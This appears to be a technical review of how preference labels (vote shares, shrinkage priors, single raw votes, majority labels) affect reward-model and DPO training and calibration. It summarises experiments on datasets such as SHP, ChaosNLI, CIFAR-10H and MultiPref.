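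The better evidence for adaptive labels comes from the Pythia results. Uniform smoothing lowered the win rate by four to six points compared with DPO, while VDPO's labels caused no such drop. VDPO finished 5.4 points ahead of the better cDPO run, about two and a half times the combined error, so the vote counts seem to have helped. The evidence from VIPO is weaker, since it was roughly level with IPO on both models and slightly behind on LLaMA.

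The errors are close to what 805 comparisons would produce by chance, so they probably leave out variation between training runs. Answer length also matters, because automatic judges tend to favour long answers. After correction for length, the win rates on LLaMA were 49.63% for VDPO, 49.74% for VIPO and 24.19% for DPO. No method raised LLaMA's length-corrected win rate above its starting point.

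In a second set of experiments, Cho and colleagues trained Pythia on UltraFeedback, which has no votes, so they converted each GPT-4 score s into 2ˢ votes. VDPO won 56.90% of its AlpacaFarm comparisons and DPO won 53.92%, but after the length correction DPO led 58.12% to 56.55%. On 500 prompts from the training set, VDPO led by 7.3 points before the correction and 4.7 after it.

These results provide little evidence about shrinkage because the invented counts are so large. A score of 8 against a 7 becomes 256 votes against 128, and adding one vote to each side only moves the label from 0.667 to 0.666. In the SHP experiments, Cho and colleagues tried values of c from 0.3 to 100 but never trained on the unshrunk share (c = 0). The main comparisons therefore can't separate the benefit of shrinking the labels from the benefit of using soft labels at all.

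The lengths of the models' answers give some indirect evidence that the labels worked as intended. In SHP, responses that won by a large margin were about 15% longer than those that won narrowly, and in UltraFeedback they were about 43% shorter. The VPO models wrote longer answers than their base methods after training on SHP and shorter ones after training on UltraFeedback, as would be expected if they learned more from clear wins. On UltraFeedback, VDPO's answers were half as long as DPO's, but overfitting may explain part of that difference, since some of DPO's long answers were repetitive.

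### Win rates are not calibration

All of these experiments measure the quality of the model's answers as judged by GPT-4-Turbo. Cho and colleagues did not compare their labels with the votes of additional people, or check whether pairs given a probability of 70% by the trained model had a p near 0.7. A model can write better answers while its probabilities remain badly calibrated. A single judge's ratings also can't show whether a model has learned that opinion on a pair is divided, which was part of the motivation for VPO.

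Kohli's experiments come closer to testing this, although the task has three possible answers instead of two, so the prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to more than two options. With ten annotators per item, Kohli added a third of an imaginary vote to each answer, or one extra vote in total. A model trained on these smoothed labels had a KL divergence of 0.137 from the full annotator distribution, against 0.136 for a model trained on all 100 annotators' answers. Smoothing closed 99% of the gap between hard labels and 100-annotator labels, a statistically significant improvement on the raw counts (p-value 0.004).

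The same adjustment did not significantly improve the model's ability to tell which items were ambiguous. This is unsurprising, because shrinkage doesn't change the order of the labels when every pair has the same number of votes. It can correct their scale, but it can't identify which 3–0 pairs are more contested than others.

### Later uses and alternatives

Cho and colleagues extended the framework to cover separate reward models in the journal version of VPO, published in *Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. Others have used the estimator to evaluate models. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection on TikTok, applies the c = 1 formula to 1,200 items with three to six annotators each. If a classifier flags an item whose label is 0.8, the item counts as 0.8 of a correct detection and 0.2 of a false alarm.

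Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, use a prior that isn't centred on one half. They built a benchmark of how well models predict the opinions of Reddit communities, and needed the share of upvotes for each comment. Their prior is centred on the upvote ratio of the whole post, r, and has the strength of k₀ votes, so a comment with U upvotes and D downvotes gets

$$\frac{rk_0+U}{k_0+U+D}.$$

The argument for symmetry depends on the first and second places in a response pair being interchangeable, so it doesn't apply to upvotes and downvotes, which mean different things.

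Shrinkage can also correct for differences between annotators. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted a line for each of 1,394 people that converts a reward model's score into that person's ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Each line was fitted to few ratings, so Raj shrank its slope and offset toward the population average. The weight on a person's own line is τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance between people and V is the sampling variance. This has the same form as Var(p)/Var(S), but Raj estimated τ² from the data, while VPO's c is set by hand.

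The typical prediction error fell from 25.5 points with one line for everyone to 23.7 with a separate line for each person, and to 23.3 with shrinkage. Most of the gain came from using separate lines. Accuracy at picking the preferred response stayed at 68.3%, because rescaling one person's scores doesn't usually reorder them. Similarly, shrinking vote shares toward one half never changes which response is ahead, so counting correct winners doesn't directly measure whether the probabilities have improved.

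In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) take a different approach to the problem VPO addresses, that standard methods treat a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote. They estimate each annotator's reliability together with the underlying preference on each pair. They keep a hard label for the winner, but give more weight in the loss to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. If all five annotators are equally reliable and the scaling coefficient is 1, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51.

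The weights depend on agreement but not on the number of votes, so one vote from such an annotator counts as much as five unanimous ones. The method also rates people by how well they match an inferred preference, which can make someone with unusual tastes look unreliable. VPO avoids that problem by treating every voter alike, but this also gives careless votes the same influence as careful ones.

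Shrinkage hasn't become standard practice. In 2026, Fang and colleagues trained on vote shares from HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and MultiPref without a prior, counting each tie as half a vote for each side, even though these are datasets where a prior would change the labels most.

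## The case for training on raw votes

The argument for training on raw votes is that labels don't need to be improved by shrinkage first, because a model averages over far more votes than any one pair receives. Suppose a reward model treats 3,000 pairs as alike, and each pair has p = 0.7 and one vote. Every label is wrong by 0.3 or 0.7, but the standard error of the average label is only 0.008. A model that fits this average has learned p almost exactly, even though no single pair has an accurate label.

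### Why the errors cancel

The argument rests on the form of the cross-entropy loss. Since log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = m, the loss on a pair with label q and margin m simplifies to

$$\ell(q,m)=\log(1+e^{m})-q\,m.$$

The label appears only in the last term, so the loss is linear in it. If V is a random label whose average over repeated vote samples is p, then

$$\mathrm{E}[\ell(V,m)]=\log(1+e^{m})-p\,m=\ell(p,m).$$

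This holds at every margin, so a single vote, a ten-vote share and the exact p give any model the same expected loss, and the same model minimises it in all three cases. Even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong and no set of scores can reproduce the true preferences, all three kinds of label lead to the same closest fit.

For vote shares, the equality holds on each pair, without averaging over repeated samples. The loss on a 2–1 pair with the label 2/3 is exactly the mean of the losses with labels 1, 1 and 0.

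Majority labels and shrunk labels are biased, so they don't have this property. Given unlimited three-vote pairs with p = 0.7, a sufficiently flexible model learns 0.784 from majority labels and 0.62 from shrunk labels with c = 1.

Calibrated labels can produce a badly calibrated model because each label is the best estimate from the votes alone, while the model also has the text as input. In the earlier one-vote dataset, p is 0.8 for half the pairs and 0.2 for the rest, and the calibrated labels are 0.68 and 0.32. If the text shows which kind of pair it is, a model trained on the raw votes learns 0.8 for the first kind, while one trained on the calibrated labels learns 0.61. The second model is underconfident because the shrinkage corrects for noise that training would have averaged out anyway.

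Li and colleagues prove a similar result for language models that write out their probability as text. They reward the model with 1 − (q − v)², where q is its stated probability and v is a single vote, 0 or 1. This is a proper scoring rule, so a model that can state any probability maximises its expected reward by stating the true probability p, even though it never gets more than one vote on a pair.

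They tested this by training Gemma-2-9B on 50,000 pairs with one vote each, then comparing its probabilities with the vote shares on 1,000 other pairs that had ten votes each. The mean squared error was 0.076, against 0.107 for the untrained model when it reasoned before answering. At most 0.025 of either figure comes from sampling error in the ten-vote shares. Calibration error did not improve for Gemma (0.088 against 0.087), but for Qwen-2.5-7B it fell from 0.169 to 0.102. The votes came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, so the experiment shows that single votes can work when they are independent, but not that human annotators' votes are independent.

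### What finer labels add

Liu and colleagues build a general theory on the same idea. Their paper makes one assumption about the label Z, that it is unbiased:

$$\mathrm{E}[Z\mid x,y_1,y_2]=p.$$

The assumption that the average of many people's answers is close to the true value is called "wisdom of the crowd", after Francis Galton's 1907 report on a competition to guess an ox's weight. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. For yes-or-no votes, the assumption requires only that annotators are drawn at random from the population, because p is defined as the share of the population that would vote yes.

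Labels from graded answers can be biased. If everyone slightly prefers the first response, p is 1, but a developer who codes "slightly better" as 0.75 gets an average label of 0.75. Dropping ties can also bias the labels. Suppose p = 0.8, 40% of the labels are 0.5 (ties) and 60% are 1. These labels average 0.8, so they are unbiased. If the developer then drops the ties, as the HelpSteer2 team did with pairs whose ratings rounded to 0, the remaining labels average 1.

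Liu and colleagues also require the loss to have what they call affinity, meaning that its average over random labels equals its value at the average label. Cross-entropy has this property, as the derivation above shows, and so does a version of the hinge loss, which penalises margins below a set size. When the labels are unbiased and the loss is affine, a given model has the same expected loss under any labelling scheme, so schemes can differ only in how well training works with a limited number of pairs.

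In the theory used to compare schemes, one label is finer than another if adding noise that averages zero to the first would produce the second. If seven of ten votes favour the first response, a vote picked at random from the ten is 1 with probability 0.7, so it equals the share plus noise that averages zero. A ten-vote share is therefore finer than a single vote, and p is finer than any share.

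The main theorem is that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit noise. For N pairs it is

$$\mathrm{Rad}=\frac1N\,\mathrm{E}\left[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon_i\,\ell\big(Z_i,h(x_i,y_{i,1},y_{i,2})\big)\right],$$

where 𝓗 is the family of models and each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The supremum picks out the model whose losses best match these random signs. A high value means that some model in the family can usually match them well, although there is nothing in them to learn. For losses with a bounded range, a standard result limits how far the expected loss on new pairs can exceed the training loss. The limit is twice the Rademacher complexity plus a term that shrinks as N grows.

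For any fixed set of signs, the sum is linear in the labels, and the maximum of linear functions is convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over noisy inputs is at least its value at the average input. Replacing noisy labels with their averages therefore cannot increase the complexity.

On this account, extra votes reduce variance, but there is no bias for them to correct. The theorem doesn't give the size of the reduction, and it compares datasets with the same number of pairs, not the same number of votes.

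Liu and colleagues estimated the size of the effect in a simulation. They took about 77,000 pairs, used a large reward model's probabilities as the true p, and trained smaller reward models for two passes over the data, using either the exact p or one simulated vote per pair as the label. The table gives averages over five runs. The loss is the cross-entropy against the exact p on held-out pairs, and RewardBench is a separate benchmark that tests whether a model picks the better response.

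| Model | Label | Loss on held-out pairs | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Exact p | 0.571 | 93.8% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | One vote | 0.574 | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Exact p | 0.570 | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | One vote | 0.571 | 93.7% | 82.4% |

On pairs like those in the training set, one vote was almost as good as knowing p exactly. This strongly supports using raw votes, although the simulated votes were unbiased by design. The gap of about five points on RewardBench shows that noisy labels can still hurt performance when a model judges unfamiliar material.

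### Individual votes against majority labels

A developer with several votes per pair might still prefer to train on the winner. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analysed how this affects calibration. In their basic model, each item has a list of numerical features, a weighted sum of the features gives its margin, and each of m annotators independently gives the positive label with probability σ(margin). They compared estimating the weights from every individual vote with estimating them from only the majority label for each item, using logistic regression, which minimises the cross-entropy loss, in both cases.

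With individual votes, the estimated weights converge to the true ones as the number of items grows, so the model is calibrated. With majority labels from m voters, the model estimates how often the majority chooses the favourite, instead of how often one person does. The weights have the right proportions, so the model picks the right winners, but they are too large by a factor that grows roughly as √m. For example, if one voter picks the favourite 70% of the time, the margin is 0.85. A majority of 15 such voters picks the favourite 95% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 2.94, about 3.5 times as large.

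Under majority voting, paying for more votes per comparison makes the model more overconfident. The developer can't correct this from the majority labels without knowing the number of voters and the function that links margins to votes. Cheng and colleagues show that different combinations of voter number, link function and model weights can produce exactly the same distribution of majority labels.

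Majority labels also waste information about the winners. In the basic case with normally distributed features, the variance of the estimated proportions falls as 1/m with individual votes but only as 1/√m with majority labels, so 16 times as many votes cut the variance by a factor of 16 with individual votes and about 4 with majority labels. When m is large, the majority is in doubt only for items with p very close to one half, so the labels of other items add little information.

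They tested the predictions on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each with 39 labels from crowdworkers. Both methods classified the birds better with more labels, but the model trained on individual labels had lower classification and calibration errors. They found the same on 441 difficult images from CIFAR-10H, a dataset of everyday objects and animals with about 50 human labels per image. On the full dataset of 10,000 images, the methods hardly differed because more than 80% of the images had unanimous labels.

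These advantages depend on the model being right about how margins turn into votes. If the sigmoid is the wrong function, extra individual votes eventually stop improving the estimated proportions, while majority labels continue to improve them at the slower rate. Cheng and Duchi (2025) show in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* that training on raw labels can fail to find the best classifier when the model is even slightly wrong, while training on aggregated labels still finds it.

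In one example, they rank three or more items from pairwise comparisons, scoring each item with ratios of preference probabilities. They prove that no convex loss applied to single comparisons can guarantee the right order, but that a simple squared-error fit to comparison frequencies can if there are at least as many comparisons as items. This fits the linearity argument, since one comparison gives an unbiased estimate of a probability but not of a ratio of probabilities. Raw votes are therefore safer for estimating p than for some of the decisions a developer might base on it. A developer who needs only the winner and doubts the Bradley-Terry model has a good reason to aggregate votes.

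### One vote at a time on CIFAR-10H

A developer with five votes on each item can train on the share of votes for each option as a soft label, or on each vote separately as a hard label. The expected loss is the same either way. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested whether the results are also the same.

They trained an image classifier from scratch on 8,000 CIFAR-10H images for 200 passes and tested it on the other 2,000. To simulate collecting fewer labels, they drew 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image from the full set of human labels. One hard-label method, multipass, cycles through an image's votes, one per pass. Another draws a label at random before each pass, in proportion to the image's vote shares. The table gives the cross-entropy loss against human label distributions on the test images, averaged over five runs (lower is better).

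| Votes per image | Soft labels | Cycling through votes | Random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.560 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.537 | 0.549 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.512 | 0.517 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.524 | 0.529 |

Hard labels had a lower loss than soft labels at every vote count, including when Gheibi and Ghazizadeh repeated the cycling method with the votes in a different order. That makes 12 comparisons, and in nine of them all five runs favoured hard labels. With only five runs each, no single comparison can remain significant after correction for 12 tests. The soft-label loss was also higher with 50 votes than with 25, which suggests substantial chance variation. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence for hard labels than the size of any one gap.

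With the full label distributions and ten runs, the difference disappeared. Random draws had a loss of 0.505 and soft labels had 0.510, with calibration errors of 0.0186 and 0.0185. Majority labels did much worse, with a loss of 0.728 and a calibration error of 0.070.

The linearity argument predicts this tie, but it doesn't explain why hard labels did better when votes were few. Changing the label on each pass may make it harder for the model to fit the errors in a five-vote share. In support of this, the gains tended to be larger on images whose sampled share was further from the full distribution, though the correlation was weak (0.05 to 0.16).

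It is uncertain how far these results carry over to preference data. Most CIFAR-10H images have an obvious answer, but annotators diverged on 24% to 39% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. Developers also rarely train reward models for close to 200 passes over the data.

### Memorising the noise

The linearity argument describes the average over repeated vote samples, but a real dataset contains only one sample. A large model can memorise each pair's label instead of averaging over similar pairs. It would then reproduce the labels' errors, which are largest on average when each label is a single vote.

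In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) give an example with three responses whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The first response wins that single comparison with probability 0.73. If each response has its own freely adjustable score, minimising the cross-entropy loss sends the margin between the first and third responses to plus or minus infinity. When the third response wins by luck, which happens with probability 0.27, a chatbot trained on these scores learns to prefer it to the first, although it is worse.

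To fix this, they soften the labels during training. After each pass, the algorithm moves every label toward the model's current prediction, so pairs with few comparisons have less influence. Like shrinkage, this keeps a single vote from counting as certainty.

The CIFAR-10H experiments show the same danger in a neural network. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew a new label for each image on every pass, the loss was 0.503. Keeping each label for 5, 10 and 50 passes raised the loss to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669, respectively. A preference dataset with one vote per pair has no new labels to draw, so the success of hard labels in their main experiment doesn't justify many passes over such a dataset.

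Reward models can memorise too. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a model with about a billion parameters on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two preference datasets. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from five, so they could measure how much more probability the model gave to the chosen response when it had trained on that pair. Training on a pair increased this probability in most cases, but rarely by much, because the model usually predicted the choice well even without having trained on the pair.

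The gains were largest where users had rated the chosen response far above the other. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a poor use of the model's capacity, which would be better used to memorise difficult cases while the model generalises to easy ones. For raw votes, the finding is less alarming than Zhu and colleagues' example, because votes on lopsided pairs usually favour the more popular response. Memorising them therefore exaggerates the probability more often than it reverses the winner. For one of the two datasets, the training loss directly used the size of the rating gap, which may explain part of the pattern there.

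The usual reply to the memorisation objection is to train for only one pass. When the model first reaches a pair, its margin m can't depend on that pair's vote, so the average slope of the loss is σ(m) − p, the same as if the label were p. On a second pass, the margin already reflects the vote, so this no longer holds. Halpern and colleagues trained their reward models for one pass, citing earlier studies in which one pass was generally enough to converge without overfitting. Zhu and colleagues also cite evidence that a reward model's test loss can rise after the first pass.

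Cho and colleagues' experiments on Reddit comments don't contradict this reply, because they used majority labels rather than raw votes. DPO with hard labels made LLaMA 7B much worse after a single pass, but those labels always favored the comment with the higher score. For the pair with scores of 15 and 14, the hard label is always 1, whereas a randomly drawn vote would be 1 only 52% of the time. The result is evidence against training on majority labels, but it doesn't show how well single votes would have worked.

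## The case for collecting many votes on each pair

A model that averages over thousands of pairs with one vote each can learn how people split on a certain kind of pair, but it can learn the split on a particular pair only if the text reveals it. Kohli and others therefore treat the disagreement on each item as information and want enough votes to measure it. A developer might need that measurement to decide which questions should get two answers instead of one, or which cases should go to a human reviewer.

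Three votes are a poor guide to how divided people are. Suppose the population is evenly split on one pair, while 70% prefer the first response on another. With three votes on each pair, the evenly split pair looks more divided in only 28% of draws and less divided in 16%. The rest are ties, since three votes can only be unanimous or split two to one. With twenty votes on each pair, the evenly split pair looks more divided in 77% of draws.

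### How much each extra vote adds

Kohli's experiments use ChaosNLI, a dataset of 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 judgments each. Annotators read a premise and a hypothesis and decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The official labels don't show how much people disagree about such items. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2017), in *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference*, used 1,000 judgments on each of 180 similar items, including two with the same official label but different levels of agreement. When the premise described three people inspecting a bicycle's front tire, 86% agreed that there were people near a bike. When a laughing boy reached for a balloon, 66% agreed that he was playing with it and 32% chose neutral.

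Kohli trained DeBERTa, a small language model that classifies text, on 2,179 of the ChaosNLI items and tested it on 467 others. The training labels were vote shares from 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 of the judgments on each item. Kohli repeated the training for each count, using five random starting points for the model and five random draws of annotators.

One of the two main scores is the KL divergence between the human answers and the model's prediction. If a share hₖ of people chose answer k and the model gave it probability gₖ, then

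$$\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,g)=\sum_k h_k\log\frac{h_k}{g_k}.$$

If people split 62%, 25% and 13% and the model predicts 80%, 15% and 5%, the KL divergence is 0.094. Training on vote shares minimises this divergence on the training items.

The other score, entropy correlation, shows whether the model is least certain about the items that divide people most. Entropy measures how spread out a set of answers is:

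$$H(h)=-\sum_k h_k\log_2 h_k.$$

Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1.58 when three answers are equally popular. Kohli calculated the entropy of the model's prediction and of the human answers for every test item, then correlated the two.

Training on majority labels gave a KL divergence of 0.232 and an entropy correlation of 0.482. Training on all 100 judgments improved these to 0.135 and 0.652. The table shows how much of each improvement was achieved with fewer votes. The last two columns come from a repeat of the experiment on DICES, a set of 990 conversations, each judged safe or unsafe by at least 58 people.

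| Votes per item | ChaosNLI, KL divergence | ChaosNLI, entropy correlation | DICES, KL divergence | DICES, entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

Kohli's explanation is that KL divergence depends mainly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few votes estimate fairly well, while entropy also depends on how the minority splits. This cannot fully explain the pattern, because it also appears in DICES, which has only two possible answers, so the minority cannot split. Sampling noise is a second reason. On ChaosNLI, the entropy of three votes on an item correlates at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, rising to 0.74 with ten votes and 0.85 with twenty. Adding pseudo-counts narrows the gap between the two scores at three votes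 but does not close it.

These correlations also give some support to training on raw votes. The model trained on three votes per item reached an entropy correlation of 0.569 on items outside its training data, so it ranked them by disagreement better than three actual votes on each would have. But ten votes on each item (0.74) outperform even the model trained on 100 judgments per item (0.652). Anyone who needs to know whether a particular item divides people would do better to collect ten votes on it than to rely on any of these models.

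The exact thresholds should not be carried over to preference data. Ten votes gave 65% to 80% of the improvement in entropy correlation, depending on the model's starting point. RoBERTa, a larger model of the same type, showed a similar gap at three votes (86% against 54%), but Kohli tested no chatbot-style models and no preference pairs. The DICES experiment differs from the main one in six ways, including the number of answers and the model's earlier training, so Kohli calls it exploratory. Every run used 100-judgment labels on a separate set of 467 items to decide when to stop training, which a developer with only three votes per item could not do.

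Kohli also kept the number of training items fixed. The cross-entropy loss has the same expected value with three votes as with 100, so the shortfall at three votes comes from training for five passes on a limited sample. With many more items, three votes on each might do nearly as well as 100. Lalor and colleagues had earlier found that 1,000 labels on each of 180 items could improve a model's accuracy more than 180,000 extra examples with one label each. The gain did not appear in every setting, and the extra examples came from a different dataset.

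### What smoothing can't supply

Label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, is the natural alternative to collecting more votes. Kohli tried five strengths from 5% to 50%. The best KL divergence was 0.175, against 0.226 for majority labels and 0.136 for 100-judgment labels in the same set of runs, so smoothing achieved more than half of the improvement without extra votes. But it gave no real improvement in entropy correlation, which stayed between 0.446 and 0.489 at every strength, against 0.487 for majority labels and 0.643 for 100-judgment labels. Smoothed labels all have the same entropy, so a model can't learn from them which items are contested.

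The Brier score, the average squared gap between predictions and human shares, makes the difference easier to see because it splits into parts. Sort the N items into bins by the model's probability for one answer. In bin j there are nⱼ items, with an average prediction ḡⱼ and an average human share h̄ⱼ, and the human share across all items averages h̄. Apart from small differences within bins,

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_j n_j(\bar g_j-\bar h_j)^2-\frac1N\sum_j n_j(\bar h_j-\bar h)^2+\frac1N\sum_i(h_i-\bar h)^2.$$

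The first term is calibration error. The second is resolution, which is large when pairs with different predictions get different human answers. The third is the variation in the human shares, which no model can change. Labelling every pair 0.5 can give zero calibration error, but it also gives zero resolution.

Kohli added up the results for the three answers:

| Training labels | Calibration error (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
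|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.033 | 0.160 | 0.118 |
| Majority with 30% smoothing | 0.012 | 0.161 | 0.095 |
| Shares of 100 judgments | 0.005 | 0.171 | 0.079 |

Smoothing removed most of the calibration error and left resolution almost unchanged. Real vote shares improved both calibration and resolution, though better resolution accounts for only about a quarter of their advantage over majority labels. The value of the extra votes therefore depends on whether a developer wants probabilities that are right on average or ones that separate contested items from clear ones.

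The model trained on 100 judgments may have had an unfair advantage, because Kohli tested it against answers from the same group of people. To check this, Kohli built training labels from 80 annotators and tested against the other 20. The entropy correlation was 0.577 with vote shares and at most 0.417 with smoothing.

Statistical models of annotator error can make estimates of preference probabilities worse. The 1979 Dawid–Skene model assumes that every item has one true answer and that annotators sometimes get it wrong. When Kohli applied it to two versions of DICES, it gave one answer a probability above 0.99 on 92% of items in the first and 98% in the second. It treated people as unreliable when they judged a conversation safe against the majority. With ten votes per item on the second version, the model's estimates had a KL divergence of 4.29 from the full set of answers, compared with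 0.32 for raw vote shares. This test uses the full vote share as the target because that is what a developer wants to estimate for a preference probability, but someone who believes in a single correct answer would dispute that choice.

### Asking annotators for probabilities

It may be possible to get more information from each person instead of asking more people. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, recruited 248 people to label 1,000 images, most of them chosen because the annotators of CIFAR-10H had disagreed about them. Each person named the most likely category and gave it a probability, and could do the same for a second category. They also marked any categories that were definitely wrong. If someone gave 70% to truck and 20% to automobile, the remaining 10% went to the other categories they had not ruled out. Each image's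 final label was the average across about six people.

Image classifiers trained on these labels had a cross-entropy loss of 1.37 on held-out CIFAR-10H labels, compared with 1.33 for labels from about 51 ordinary votes per image and 2.03 for hard labels. Both soft-label results had a margin of error of 0.07. Six people who gave probabilities were about as useful as 51 who each picked one category, but Collins and colleagues warn that each probability judgment took considerably longer. The saving in people may also look larger than it is, because the first few ordinary votes provide most of the improvement. On ChaosNLI, five votes achieved 85% of the improvement in KL divergence.

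Averaged probabilities also measure something different from a vote share. If everyone is 51% sure that a blurry image shows a frog, everyone votes for frog and the share is 1, while the average probability is 0.51. The average is arguably the better label for the image, but if everyone were 51% sure which item they preferred in a pair, 0.51 would be a badly wrong estimate of p. Collins and colleagues also had annotators consider how 100 other workers might respond. For preferences, that kind of question comes closer to measuring p, if people can answer it accurately.

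### Reward models built on disagreement

In the weighted group of reward functions that Halpern and colleagues train, the estimate of p is the total weight α_j of the functions r_j that prefer the first response:

$$\hat p=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\left[r_j(x,y_1)>r_j(x,y_2)\right].$$

A small group of functions is enough to approximate the preference probability p. If each of k equally weighted functions represents the preferences of one randomly chosen person, the estimate is a vote share from k votes. Its expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Since this bound holds on average over choices of k people, at least one choice must do as well. Eight functions can therefore bring the average squared error down to at most 1/32, or about 0.031. But in general, no efficient method can find a group that matches p exactly unless P = NP, even when every p is known.

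In practice, they train one function on the vote shares, train the next on the remaining gap, and adjust the weights each time. They tested this with Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries with an average of 7.6 votes per pair, and PersonalLLM, where ten reward models supply the votes. In many cases, two to four functions together had a lower error on new prompts than the best possible single function that always picks a winner.

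When the preference probability p is 0.7, a function that picks the winner has a squared error of 0.09, while a single Bradley-Terry model with a margin of 0.85 has almost none. Doing better than the winner-picking function is therefore a weak reason to use several functions. A better reason is that each can train its own chatbot, which gives users a range of coherent viewpoints. The functions don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people, because many different mixtures of opinion produce the same vote shares.

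Few votes are less of a problem for this method than its purpose would suggest. For a vote share S from n independent votes,

$$\mathrm{E}\left[(\hat p-S)^2\right]=(\hat p-p)^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The last term is the same for every group of functions, so the group with the lowest expected error against the vote shares is also the closest to the true preferences. Measuring how close it is requires more votes per pair. On evenly split pairs with four votes each, a group that matched the true preferences exactly would still have an expected error of 0.0625, twice the limit that the theorem guarantees for eight functions.

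The argument also depends on the votes coming from independently chosen people, which may not be true of the data. Halpern and colleagues report that the majority option on MultiPref pairs received 63% of the votes on average. With four independent votes per pair, the average would be at least 69%, even if the population were evenly split on every pair. The low figure could be because MultiPref used two crowdworkers and two experts on each pair, or because some annotators declared ties.

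Fang and colleagues want a single reward model to distinguish two similar responses from two different ones that split opinion. Their model gives each response an average score r and a standard deviation s, which represents how much its worth varies. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the preference probability is

$$p=\Phi\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right).$$

Comparisons alone can't determine the values of r and s, however many votes there are, because doubling every r and every s, or adding a constant to every r, leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

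To fix the scale, Fang and colleagues add two labels for each response, stating whether its worth exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal scores for the probabilities of passing each threshold, then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. A response that passes the lower threshold with probability 84% and the higher one with probability 50% has r = 1 and s = 2. If the probability of passing the lower threshold were 98% instead, r would still be 1 but s would be about 1.

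Existing preference datasets mostly lack such labels, so the team created them by applying two cut-offs to scores from another reward model or from DeepSeek's language models. The spread their model learns therefore depends partly on one automated scorer, not only on disagreement between people. Without the extra labels, the model performed about as well as Bradley-Terry. With labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model trained on MultiPref scored 80.4% on RewardBench, against 71.7% for Bradley-Terry trained on vote shares. On PPE-P, it scored 58.2%, against 59.3% for Bradley-Terry. Some of the gain on RewardBench may come from information about answer quality in the stronger model's labels.

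Fang and colleagues handle small vote counts as the advocates of raw votes do. Their theory assumes that vote shares are unbiased, their loss is linear in the share, and a pair with three votes has as much influence as a pair with ten. So both methods aim to learn how much voters disagree, and both rely on averaging across pairs to do so.

### Calibrating a finished model instead

The strongest challenge to collecting many votes for training comes from a study of cyberbullying. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the benefit of training on vote shares a developer could get by adjusting a model trained only on majority labels. They used 9,553 Instagram comments, each labelled by five people, and trained DeBERTa to grade comments as mild, moderate or severe. All five people agreed on the grade for only 4.1% of them.

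They trained two versions of the same model, one on majority labels and one on the annotators' vote shares, and tested each on threads it had not trained on. They then applied increasingly detailed corrections to the majority-trained version. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single number, which reduces the confidence of an overconfident model. A larger correction uses 12 numbers to convert the model's three probabilities into three new ones. They fitted this correction first to majority labels and then to vote shares.

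| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.182 |
| With 12-number correction fitted to majority labels | 0.164 |
| With 12-number correction fitted to vote shares | 0.144 |
| Trained on vote shares, with the same correction | 0.137 |

Training on vote shares helped by only 0.007 once both versions had the same correction. The advantage appeared with all five random seeds, and also when the team withheld one annotator's label from training and calibration to use as the test. Calibration alone produced about 95% of the total improvement. Bisharat and colleagues also found small gains from retraining on a dataset about irony and another about abuse, although the 12-number correction was no better than temperature scaling there.

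Even a perfect model would not score zero, because five labels are only a sample. Bisharat and colleagues estimate the lowest achievable score at 0.069, so the final improvement is about 3% of the possible improvement. Their estimate is probably too low, because it treats the observed split on each comment as the true split, and five votes are on average more unanimous than the population. Correcting for this raises the estimate to about 0.086. The percentages change a little, but calibration still accounts for most of the gain.

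The 12-number correction hardly needs repeated votes either. In that comparison, its Brier score was 0.146 whether the team fitted it to one label per comment or to all five. It has so few parameters that errors in individual labels average out across the dataset, as they do when a reward model trains on single votes.

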